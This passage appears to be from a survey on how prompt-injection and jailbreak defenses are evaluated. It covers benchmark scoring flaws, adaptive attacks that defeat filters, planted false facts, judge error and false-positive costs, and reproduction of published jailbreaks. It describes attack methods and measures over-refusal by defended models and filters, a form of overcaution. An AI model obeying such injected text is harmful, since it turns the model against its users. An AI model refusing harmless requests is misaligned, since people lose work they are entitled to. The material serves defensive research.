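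The researchers restored the missing information and changed the checks to test content instead of exact counts. The share of user tasks that undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 percent, while the ASR stayed at about 34 percent. The Sanitizer also appeared less useful after the changes. It raised the share of completed tasks from 60.9 to 68.0 percent on the original benchmark, but only from 72.2 to 72.6 percent on the revised one.

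The overwritten bill is clearly a mistake, but the message count is more debatable. Utility under attack excludes runs with harmful side effects, such as sending the attacker's link, so the agent that sends both messages should fail. But requiring an exact count would also fail an agent that harmlessly split the summary into two messages. The revised benchmark's fix gives credit to some agents that also obeyed the attacker, so its utility figures aren't comparable with the old ones.

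ASB has a flaw that affects its attack success rate. The agent plans its steps and picks tools for each one. ASB then adds the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent picked it, and counts a call to that tool as a successful attack. In one example, a financial agent picked a market-data tool and a portfolio manager, and ASB added a tool called LoanFraud. Adding the tool automatically defeats the purpose of the test, which is to see whether planted text can change what the agent does.

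When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tool, the ASR for undefended GPT-4o fell from 67.5 to 9.25 percent. They conclude that the benchmark itself had caused most of the apparent attack success, which is true for GPT-4o but not for Llama 3.3 70B, where the ASR fell only from 62.6 to 52.9 percent.

An agent can also pass ASB's test of usefulness without completing the task, because the test checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool available. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using both benchmarks and switch to their corrected version of AgentDojo.

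Jailbreak benchmarks have flaws too. Beyer and colleagues found that attack code in HarmBench and in a popular version of GCG often fails to exclude special tokens, the control markers that separate parts of a conversation. Ordinary users can't enter these tokens, so attacks that use them overstate what a user could do. AdvBench also includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and a model that answers one may be doing what its developer intended.

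### Defenses that don't generalize

Fixing the scoring doesn't show whether a defense works on other tasks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for combining attacks, defenses and datasets, and uses it to test eight defenses on 13 datasets. The tasks include answering questions, summarizing documents and completing code. The attacker tries to insert a phishing link or an advertisement, or to convince the user that their access has expired or the system has failed. Older benchmarks often give the attacker an arbitrary goal, such as printing a set phrase.

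The platform's adaptive attack has black-box access. An attacking model rewrites the injection in ten styles, then keeps revising it based on whether the defense blocked the text or the target didn't follow it. Both the attacker and the target were Qwen3-4B. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with the same defenses' rates on two older benchmarks, OpenPromptInjection and SEP.

| Defense | OpenPromptInjection (%) | SEP (%) | PIArena, static template (%) | PIArena, adaptive attack (%) |
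|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 72 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 86 |
| SecAlign++ | 1 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| DataFilter | 7 | 1 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | 31 | 69 | 58 | 92 |
| Data Sentinel | 0 | 29 | 12 | 45 |
| PromptGuard | 0 | 0 | 25 | 92 |
| Attention Tracker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 0 | 22 | 79 |

Three defenses had attack success rates of zero on both older benchmarks, but two of them failed against most adaptive attacks. The third, Attention Tracker, held up against them only because it also blocked most harmless text.

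The PIArena columns average over all 13 datasets, which hides large differences between tasks. The static template never succeeded against PromptGuard when the model answered questions about short passages, but it succeeded in 83 percent of cases when the model summarized long government reports. For PIGuard, the rate rose from 0 to 72 percent. With no defense, the same template succeeded slightly less often on the government reports, so a stronger attack doesn't explain the difference. A developer who tested either filter only on short passages would have missed the failures on long reports.

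Geng and colleagues also tested larger models with the plainest attack, which states the attacker's instruction without disguise. It succeeded in 31 percent of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70 percent on GPT-5 and 83 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. So a benchmark can be saturated even if the problem is unsolved, and even a static attack can become effective again when it is given new goals. However, these models only had to add text to an answer, which may look less suspicious than sending money.

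### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In the older injection benchmarks, the user's request usually determines what the agent should do, and the text the agent reads only supplies details. A defense can then score well by making the agent ignore any text that might change its plan. Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the agent's next action must depend on what it finds. For example, a user might ask the agent to book an outdoor venue if the forecast is dry and an indoor one otherwise. An attacker can then plant a false forecast without giving any instruction.

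Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around five kinds of context-dependent task:

- choosing a tool
- filling in details such as an account number
- following an if-then condition
- calculating or comparing values
- following instructions in a document that the user has told the agent to obey

Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defenses and judged from the designs alone that 34 can't support such tasks. They also tested eight defenses on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool. They did little against attacks that changed an account number, a condition or a calculation, because the agent still called a permitted tool. Progent also made the agent fail most ordinary tasks in this benchmark. A single small model is a narrow basis for general conclusions, but the weakness against the second kind of attack follows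 from the design, because a rule about which tools an agent may call doesn't check whether the forecast is true.

Geng and colleagues got a similar result by planting false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases both with no defense and with PIGuard. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) helps explain why filters struggle here. It describes a test with 8,400 emails, in which two versions of an email differed only in one clause, and one version claimed authority for a request. Two of Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the claim of authority might be genuine, even a much better classifier couldn't tell from the email alone whether the request was legitimate.

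Other researchers have started to build benchmarks of this kind. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces AgentLure, whose 40 tasks leave details out of the user's request so that the agent has to look them up. Until defense papers commonly use such tests, a low ASR on AgentDojo may partly reflect tasks where ignoring the context barely hurts performance.

### When the judge is wrong

Jailbreak benchmarks and PIArena rely on LLM judges, which make mistakes. A judge may count a failed attack as a success if the answer sounds compliant but contains nothing harmful, such as an enthusiastic opening followed by vague generalities. It may miss a real success if the harmful content is in a form that was rare in its training data, such as a language other than English. Checks in code can also miss successes. Wang and colleagues argue that exact matching understates the ASR when an attack achieves its purpose but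 differs in some detail from what the code checks for.

Let *a* be the true ASR, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured ASR = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

If *t* is 90 percent and *f* is 5 percent, a defense with a true ASR of 2 percent gets a measured ASR of 6.7 percent, and an undefended model with a true ASR of 60 percent gets 56 percent. The judge's errors make the defense look more than three times as vulnerable as it is, and the undefended model slightly safer than it is.

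Judges' error rates can also vary between the systems being compared. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, on about 5.3 million answers. The resulting ASRs differed by up to 25 percent for some attacks and 24 percent for some models. They also cite earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged more answers from models with Circuit Breakers than from ordinary models. Unless someone checked the answers by hand, these errors would make the defense look worse than it is.

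A judge's mistakes inflate measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts, because one wrong verdict is enough to count as a success. PAIR uses up to 60 answers per request. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent, of requests that the attack never broke in 60 attempts.

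Xu and colleagues measure a judge's bias as the difference between its ASR and the ASR from human labels. This is useful but can miss errors that cancel out, since a judge that misses ten real successes and counts ten failures as successes has a difference of zero. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found 98 percent correct. That is accurate enough to trust an ASR of 79 percent, but not to distinguish an ASR of 1 percent from zero.

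### What zero successes can show

Even with a perfect judge, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a defense stops every attack in 80 cases. If the true ASR is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest ASR that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

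The true ASR could therefore be as high as 3.7 percent. The limit would be higher if the cases weren't independent, and many AgentDojo cases share an attacker goal or user task.

This calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. AgentDojo's own attack never beat the Sanitizer in the 105 Slack cases, so the same formula gives an upper limit of 2.8 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' new attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time in the same environment. Testing the old attack on more cases would have lowered the limit, but it still wouldn't have applied to the new attacks.

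Small samples also make it hard to compare defenses. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 cases are consistent with a true attack success rate of 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Jailbreak datasets typically have 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining how the prompts were chosen. Two papers that both use AdvBench can therefore have few prompts in common.

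### Why shared benchmarks are still useful

Without shared cases, every team would choose its own tasks and goals, and readers would have little basis for comparing defenses. Nasr and colleagues could compare static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses because all seven ran on the same AgentDojo cases. Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes. Without it, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not have diagnosed the faults in AgentDojo and ASB or published corrected versions.

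Small benchmarks are also quicker to run. A full AgentDojo run with attacks on undefended GPT-4o took Bhagwatkar and colleagues about an hour and forty minutes. GCG, by contrast, needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each request at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets but accept that small ones let university labs test ideas quickly, and that 50 prompts can be enough when an effect is large. An attack that succeeds in 48 of 50 cases has clearly defeated the defense, but the uncertainty from a small sample matters much more when a paper claims that almost no attacks succeed.

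Fixed benchmarks also suit regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. If a company replaces the model behind its agent and an attack from 2024 starts working again, the company finds out within hours. For this purpose it doesn't matter that the attacks are old and public, since real attackers can use them too.

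## False positives and lost usefulness

Attack success rate (ASR) alone can make an unusable defense look perfect, because a defense that blocks every input has an ASR of zero. Some real defenses are nearly as unusable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an injection detector on τ-bench's customer conversations, with GPT-4o as the agent. The detector cut the ASR from 56.1 percent to zero, but also cut benign utility from 51.7 to 6.9 percent.

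The same researchers' AgentDojo results include several defenses that an ASR alone would rank badly:

| Defense | ASR (%) | Benign utility (%) | Utility under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 83.0 | 50.0 |
| Injection detector | 8.0 | 41.5 | 21.1 |
| Choosing tools before reading data | 6.8 | 73.1 | 56.3 |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8 | 85.5 | 67.3 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 74.1 | 69.2 |

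The detector and the tool rule have similar ASRs, but the detector halves the agent's usefulness, while the tool rule reduces it by about ten points. Under attack, the agent with the detector also completed fewer user tasks than the agent with no defense, so the detector would help an attacker who only wanted to stop people from getting their work done.

False-positive counts miss some of the lost usefulness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their Sanitizer had no false positives, yet benign utility fell by nine points. They examined the nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs and attributed seven of the declines to the agent's own mistakes. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed, which a user would call a false positive even though the detection statistics don't count it as one.

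### Rare attacks and long tasks

Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 documents, and 10 of them carry injections. Its detector catches 90 percent of injections and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1 percent. It will catch 9 injections and raise about 1,000 false alarms (0.01 × 99,990). Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged documents will contain an injection.

In general, let *b* be the share of documents that carry injections, *t* the share of injections that the detector catches, and *f* its FPR. Then

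share of alarms that are real = *b* × *t* ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

For half of this company's alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless documents. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher would take a test of about 33,000 harmless documents, even if the detector raised no false alarms on any of them.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues pair each attacked web page with a clean copy, so half of the test pages are attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, caught about 97 percent of the attacks in the pages' HTML and flagged 14.3 percent of the clean copies, so 87 percent of its flags were correct. If only one page in 10,000 carried an injection,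 as in the example above, only about one flag in 1,500 would be correct.

Nobody knows the true share of web pages with injections, but Chen and colleagues' data collection suggests that false alarms are common in practice. A classifer in a working browser agent had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched a list of telltale patterns, removed duplicates, and had three language models vote on the rest. The models confirmed injections on about 58,000 pages. Even if all of those had come from the classifier, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right. That is far below 87 percent, though the voting models may have missed some injections, and an operator might deliberately set such a classifier to flag too much.

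As with the invented email filter, false alarms add up over a task. If a detector checks every tool output and each harmless output has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering it, it will interrupt about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰) of tasks with 20 harmless outputs. To interrupt no more than 1 percent of those tasks, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 percent.

In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because they tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. They might interrupt nearly every task for an agent that reads instruction manuals and none for an agent that reads weather reports. The average number of interrupted tasks would then be lower than the formula predicts, but some users would find the product useless.

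### Detectors that flag everything or nothing

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on long documents of four kinds: academic papers sent for review, résumés, email threads and code changes. They generated 100 documents of each kind, thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The attack was a fixed message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference's organizers. These are averages over the four kinds of document:

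| Detector | Harmless documents flagged (%) | Attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 36 | 11 |
| Data Sentinel | 83 | 4 |
| Protect AI's detector | 0 | 100 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100 | 0 |
| Embedding-based classifier | 0 | 100 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 | 0 |
| PIShield | 0 | 44 |
| PromptGuard | 1 | 60 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 71 | 1 |

If a detector flagged documents at random, its false positive and false negative rates would add up to about 100 percent. Four of the nine detectors did no better than chance because they gave every document the same verdict. The pattern was much the same on real papers, résumés, emails and code changes.

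These rates describe a detector on one kind of text, so a single FPR in a defense paper is weak evidence about a product whose users send different text. Jia and colleagues had tested PromptGuard on short texts from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, and it flagged 89 percent of the harmless ones. On the long documents it flagged 1 percent. Attention Tracker flagged none of the harmless short texts and 36 percent of the long ones. Known-answer detection, which missed every attack in *PromptSleuth*, flagged everything here.

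One possible remedy is to cut a long document into pieces, check each piece and flag the document if any piece looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues tried this with pieces of various sizes. Smaller pieces led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and no detector did well on both measures at any size. As with tool outputs, every check can raise a false alarm, so a harmless document in 20 pieces has 20 chances of being flagged.

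On the web pages in *BrowseSafe++*, some current general-purpose models also raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21 percent of the clean pages, depending on the format, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21 to 28 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 percent but missed more attacks. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their own paired pages flagged 1.4 percent of the clean pages in HTML and up to 7.4 percent in other formats, and it caught more attacks than Opus. Its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, which gave it an advantage over models that had never seen pages from that collection.

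### What sets off a false refusal

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes false refusals to superficial similarities among the attacks used in training. The injected instruction usually comes last, for instance, and uses words such as "ignore" or "override". A model can then learn to reject inputs with those features instead of learning to recognize an attempt to redirect it.

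Researchers tested the effect of position by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 with StruQ's training refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. Without that training, it refused 4 percent of the second questions. Mistral with SecAlign's training refused 1.1 percent of the first questions and 89.6 percent of the second. Since every question was harmless and came from the same exam, position is a convincing explanation for the difference.

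Some of these refusals may not be mistakes. A model that ignores the second question is doing what StruQ's designers wanted if the tester put that question in the part of the prompt StruQ reserves for data, but it is failing if the user asked both questions.

The evidence on trigger words varies by product. Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, then removed those words and ran the filters again:

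| Filter | Flagged with trigger words (%) | Flagged without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Trigger words account for more than half of Protect AI's false alarms and nearly all of PromptGuard 2's, but hardly any of Deepset's, which flagged most of the prompts with or without those words. According to the paper's summary, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 percent. That figure comes from comparing the prompts with a different set of ordinary prompts, so it also reflects other differences between the two sets. Removing the words from the same prompts is a cleaner test, where the largest effect is 30 points.

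The third claim, that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, has the least support. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, which are unlike the defenses' training data. But they didn't compare it with accuracy on familiar topics, and most of the averages match those from the two-question test, so position could explain much of the loss. The mathematics questions can't show a loss, because even the undefended models got all 30 wrong.

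The paper reports accuracy losses of up to 40 percent. The largest drop in its overall results is 32.5 points, from 65.0 to 32.5 percent correct, for Llama 3 with StruQ on MMLU. On the second questions alone, accuracy fell from 62.0 to 5.0 percent.

### Usefulness lost without any alarm

Defensive training can make a model less useful even when it refuses nothing. The StruQ and SecAlign papers checked for this with a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's. The reference was an older OpenAI model, and the defended and undefended models beat it about equally often, so the papers concluded that the training had preserved the models' usefulness.

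Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with the undefended Llama 3 as the reference. A defended model that was just as good would win about half the time. StruQ won 21.6 percent of the comparisons and SecAlign 36.4 percent. A weak reference can hide a loss of quality because the undefended model and a worse defended model can both beat it.

They also scored the models against known correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

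| Model | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 |

MMLU's questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Both defenses removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. SecAlign did better than StruQ on win rate but answered fewer questions correctly, so the choice of measure can also change which defense appears to reduce usefulness less.

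Low attack success rates may partly come from this kind of damage. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a range of defenses and averaged the results over PIArena's 13 datasets. None of the defenses both kept the system useful and resisted the attack. Those that resisted better also blocked harmless text indiscriminately. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues found that the filters they broke already had higher false positive rates than the other defenses, and that catching the successful attacks would have raised those rates much further.

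### How a report can hide the cost

The simplest way for an evaluation to miss lost usefulness is to measure only attacks. The detector that ruined the agent's performance on τ-bench also lowered the ASR on InjecAgent, which doesn't measure usefulness and so couldn't reveal the loss. LongPIBench doesn't measure it either for defenses that aim to neutralize an injection instead of reporting it. PromptLocate, which finds and deletes the injected passage, had the lowest ASR of these defenses overall. But it runs on whatever Data Sentinel flags, and Data Sentinel flagged 83 percent of the harmless documents. Liu and colleagues don't report what, if anything, PromptLocate deleted from those documents, such as résumés and papers, before the model assessed them.

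Choosing easy harmless inputs can also make a defense's false positive rate look low. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1 percent of the ordinary prompts in Li and colleagues' test, but 58.5 percent of the harmless prompts that contained trigger words. Testers can also make the task too easy by accident if they take attacks from one source and harmless text from another, because a detector can then score well by recognizing the topic or the layout. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues paired each page containing an injection with a clean copy that was otherwise identical.

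Overall accuracy hides false alarms when attacks are rare. In the example with 100,000 documents, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate, while the one that caught nine of the ten injections would be only 99.0 percent accurate. Accuracy on a balanced test can make a detector look usable when it isn't. GPT-6 Astra was 91 percent accurate on web pages but had an FPR of 14 percent.

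Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. Some papers avoid the choice by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, but the detector may use a different one. In Jia and colleagues' tests on MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 and still missed 69 percent of the attacks because its threshold was wrong for that data. PromptGuard had an FPR of 89 percent despite an AUC of 0.92. A tester who picked Attention Tracker's threshold after looking at the test data could have reported no missed attacks and no false alarms, but an operator couldn't have repeated that result without knowing in advance which texts were attacks.

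The false positive rate can depend on how refusals are counted. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify pages, it refused for 25 to 30 percent of them. Its false positive rate in HTML was 6.5 percent on the pages it did classify, and 23.6 percent if refusals counted as flags. The second figure is more relevant to an operator whose system stops when the model refuses.

### Measuring on real traffic

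Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers avoids several of these problems. The classifiers are filters that check requests and answers for dangerous material, trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's 2025 paper reports that they raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. Its 2026 paper reports that a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic. The successor saves computation by screening every exchange with a classifier that needs little of it and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

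On a service that handles a million requests a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 extra refusals each day, while a rate of 0.05 percent would mean 500 refusals each day in total, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Neither is strictly a false positive rate, since some of the requests may have deserved refusal. But both come from real customer requests, which include odd phrasing and subjects that a benchmark's designer wouldn't think of.

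The 2025 paper's best-known evidence of robustness comes from an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Human attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on that prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden questions. The 0.38-point figure comes from a later, more permissive version, which Anthropic tested mainly with automated attacks.

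### When harmless text contains instructions

Counting false positives requires a definition of harmless text, which is hard to write for injections because ordinary emails and web pages are full of instructions, including the button labels and help text on web pages. A rule that treats every instruction in outside text as an attack would be easy to apply but would make an email assistant nearly useless. It would also fail on the AgentPI tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document.

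Chen and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an injection is an instruction that tries to redirect an agent away from its task. Whether a text counts as an injection then depends on the task as well as the text. "Forward this to the accounts department" is part of the job if the user asked the agent to process the day's invoices, but suspicious if the user asked for a summary. A benchmark that labels texts without specifying a task may count false alarms in a way that doesn't match any real use.

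Jailbreak filters have a similar problem with requests that are acceptable from some people and not from others. A question about how a poison works may come from a nurse or a poisoner, and a developer may deliberately refuse both. Evaluations should still report that the nurse was refused, because the nurse goes without an answer whether or not the refusal was deliberate.

### When a costly defense is worth having

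High false positive rates don't make a detector worthless. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Whether one is worth running depends on what it prevents and what its errors cost. If an attack that gets through succeeds with probability *s* and then does damage *L*, and each false alarm costs *C*, the detector pays for itself when

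*b* × *t* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *C*.

In the example of 100,000 documents, suppose that 3 percent of injections would work on the undefended agent, which is within the range of 0.5 to 4 percent that Chen and colleagues found when they replayed injections from live websites. Catching nine injections then prevents 0.27 successful attacks on average and comes with 1,000 false alarms, or about 3,700 false alarms per prevented attack. If each false alarm takes someone a minute to clear, preventing one attack takes about 62 hours of work. That would be well worth it for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, but not for one that summarizes newsletters.

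Operators can also change *C*. A false alarm does much less harm if the system asks the user to confirm a payment than if it abandons the task, although users who see too many such questions may start to approve them without reading. Operators can reduce the number of checks in a long task by running the detector only before actions that are hard to undo. Both are choices about the product rather than the detector, so a defense paper can't settle them. It can report the FPR at a stated threshold, on a described set of harmless text, and let operators put in their own values for the rest.

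## Whether results can be reproduced

To check a published attack success rate (ASR), we can test whether the code runs, whether it produces the number in the paper, and whether the paper's conclusion holds for a newer model. A result can pass one of these checks and fail the next, so calling a paper reproducible means little without specifying which checks it passed.

### Running the code

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines 744 papers that used machine learning, published from 2013 to 2022 at the four security conferences that *Chasing Shadows* later covered. These papers predate nearly all work on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers found code for 298 of them (40 percent) and tried to run all of it. They spent up to an hour on setup and debugging, trained models for up to ten hours, and counted a result as reproduced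 if it came within 5 percent of the published figure.

Fifty-six percent of the code didn't run. Another 18 percent ran but lacked files, settings or useful output; one program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". Only 20 percent of the code reproduced the published results, which amounts to about 8 percent of all 744 papers.

These failures are mostly evidence of poor packaging, not of false results. Only 4 percent of the code gave a different result, and when the code produced a number that the researchers could compare, it matched about five times out of six. A more patient team would have got more of the code running. But rerunning code can't catch a mistake in the code itself because, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, a bug that led to a false claim will lead to it again.

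### What a badge certifies

Security conferences try to improve this through artifact evaluation. An artifact is the code, data and other material behind a paper. Authors submit it after acceptance, and a committee of researchers tries to use it and awards badges. IEEE S&P's *Badges* page defines three:

- **Available:** the artifact is in a permanent public archive.
- **Functional:** it is documented and complete, and runs on machines other than the authors' own.
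- **Reproduced:** the committee used it to obtain the paper's main results, within an allowed tolerance. For long experiments, authors may propose a smaller version.

USENIX Security now rejects papers whose authors don't share their artifacts and can't give a satisfactory reason. Checks of whether the artifacts work and whether the results can be reproduced are optional, according to the conference's *Submission instructions*. For the NDSS 2026 conference, secartifacts' *Results* page lists 114 evaluated artifacts, of which 112 were available, 97 functional and 70 reproduced.

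In June 2026, secartifacts' list for USENIX Security included three papers with language-model jailbreaks or prompt injection in their titles. All three had only the Available badge, so no committee had confirmed their results. The researchers may not have applied for the other badges, so this doesn't mean the code failed.

It isn't clear how much the committees have helped. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how many papers released code after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee (*p* = 0.068). The test is weak because it seems to cover all four conferences, and the other three had no committee in those years. At USENIX Security, code that had gone through the committee worked more often than code that hadn't, though authors with working code are more likely to submit it. When the researchers rechecked the badges of 19 papers from 2022, they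 agreed with the committee on 15. Most disagreements came from outdated software packages or files that only the committee could open.

Artifacts can also become unusable after they earn a badge. Ballon's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* describes a 2026 study of 97 artifacts that held one of their conference's highest badges. About 12 percent had vanished or lacked essential parts, and another 23 artifacts needed special hardware or software. Of the remaining 62, the researchers got 43 running within an hour, and only 23 took less than ten minutes of work. Three artifacts no longer worked four months after the researchers first ran them. Two of the researchers, Mirkovic and Balenson, propose in *Living Artifacts* (2026) that published code stay open to updates by other teams, so that it keeps working as other software changes.

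For a defense, even the highest badge covers only the attacks that the authors chose. The filter described earlier, which searches for the exact opening words of a benchmark's attack message, could earn all three badges with an ASR of 0 percent, because anyone who runs the authors' code on the same attacks will also get 0 percent.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether published numbers can be reproduced. Their system uses AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent reads the paper, along with the original code if there is any, and writes a detailed plan. A second writes the program, and a third compares it with the plan line by line and sends it back for correction. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

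The system then runs the attack under the paper's own conditions, as far as possible, with the same requests, target model, settings and judge. For each attack the researchers calculated

gap = reproduced ASR − published ASR.

Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers, 22 of them with the original code and 8 from the text alone. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

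An average near zero doesn't mean that each reproduction was close, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one attack came out 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their average gap would be zero. Ignoring the signs, the 30 reproductions were off by 5.7 points on average, and six were off by more than 10:

| Attack | Original code used | Published ASR (%) | Reproduced ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
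|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0 | 88.0 | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Yes | 48.0 | 64.4 | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0 | 90.0 | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 58.9 | 72.4 | +13.5 |
| SCP | No | 91.8 | 80.0 | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0 | 56.0 | −16.0 |

The overall average also combines two groups of attacks with different results. Calculations from the paper's figures show that the 22 attacks with code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, while the 8 without code averaged 4.5 points below theirs.

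The procedure pushed the average up. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent got one chance to find and fix the problem, but attacks that overshot got no review. Six attacks went through this repair, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small but not the near-perfect agreement that the headline figure suggests.

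A success rate above the published one is also a failure to reproduce the result. Fang and colleagues attribute the SATA-MLM gap to better retries and a more consistent focus, which produced fewer invalid or refused responses. The rebuilt version is therefore probably a better attack than the original, which makes it useful for testing a defense but doesn't confirm the published 68 percent.

Some of the gaps may come from how success was measured rather than from the code. Three attacks originally had human judges, whom the researchers replaced with GPT-4o. They manually checked the code for four attacks, including ReNeLLM, and judged all four faithful to the originals. The rebuilt ReNeLLM differs only in small ways, such as using one fixed temperature instead of picking a new one for each call, but its attack success rate was still 13.5 points higher than the original's.

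The original code matters most for complicated attacks. Fang and colleagues built five attacks from the papers' text alone and again with the original code. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 66.5 percent without the code and 86.3 percent with it, compared with 77.0 percent reported in the papers. For GTA, an attack that takes several rounds of conversation, the ASR was about 51 percent without the code and 100 percent with it.

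A reproduction can also fail because of whoever attempts it. When the researchers had a different model, Kimi-K2.5, do the planning, GTA's attack success rate fell from 100 to 46 percent, even though the original code was available. With no planner, the rate was 94 percent. A human team that got 46 percent might have concluded that the paper exaggerated.

Mistakes in rebuilding an attack are especially misleading in tests of defenses, because they often weaken the attack and so make the defense look stronger than it is. A team that tests its defense against its own copy of GTA should therefore first check that the copy works when the defense is off.

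*Jailbreak Foundry* tested its attacks on models with no added protection, so it provides no direct evidence about defenses. Fang and colleagues leave defenses to future work, including a system that would rebuild them from papers as theirs does for attacks. Testers can use the 30 attacks to rule out weak defenses quickly, but withstanding a fixed list of attacks doesn't show that a defense works.

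### The same test on another model

Fang and colleagues also ran the 30 attacks on ten models, using the same set of requests and the same judge throughout. The average ASR was 78.8 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5 percent on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 percent on GPT-OSS-120B. Results varied widely between attacks. JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 94 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B. Mousetrap succeeded 82 percent of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, which resisted most of the other attacks.

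The rebuilt version of TAP had an ASR of 86 percent on GPT-4o, close to the published 94 percent, but 0 percent on GPT-5.1. The failure on GPT-5.1 may be partly because the researchers kept each attack's original settings, since Hofer and colleagues found, with prompt injections, that TAP does much better when a stronger model writes the attacks. The result is therefore evidence that the published version of TAP does not work on GPT-5.1, but not that the method is obsolete.

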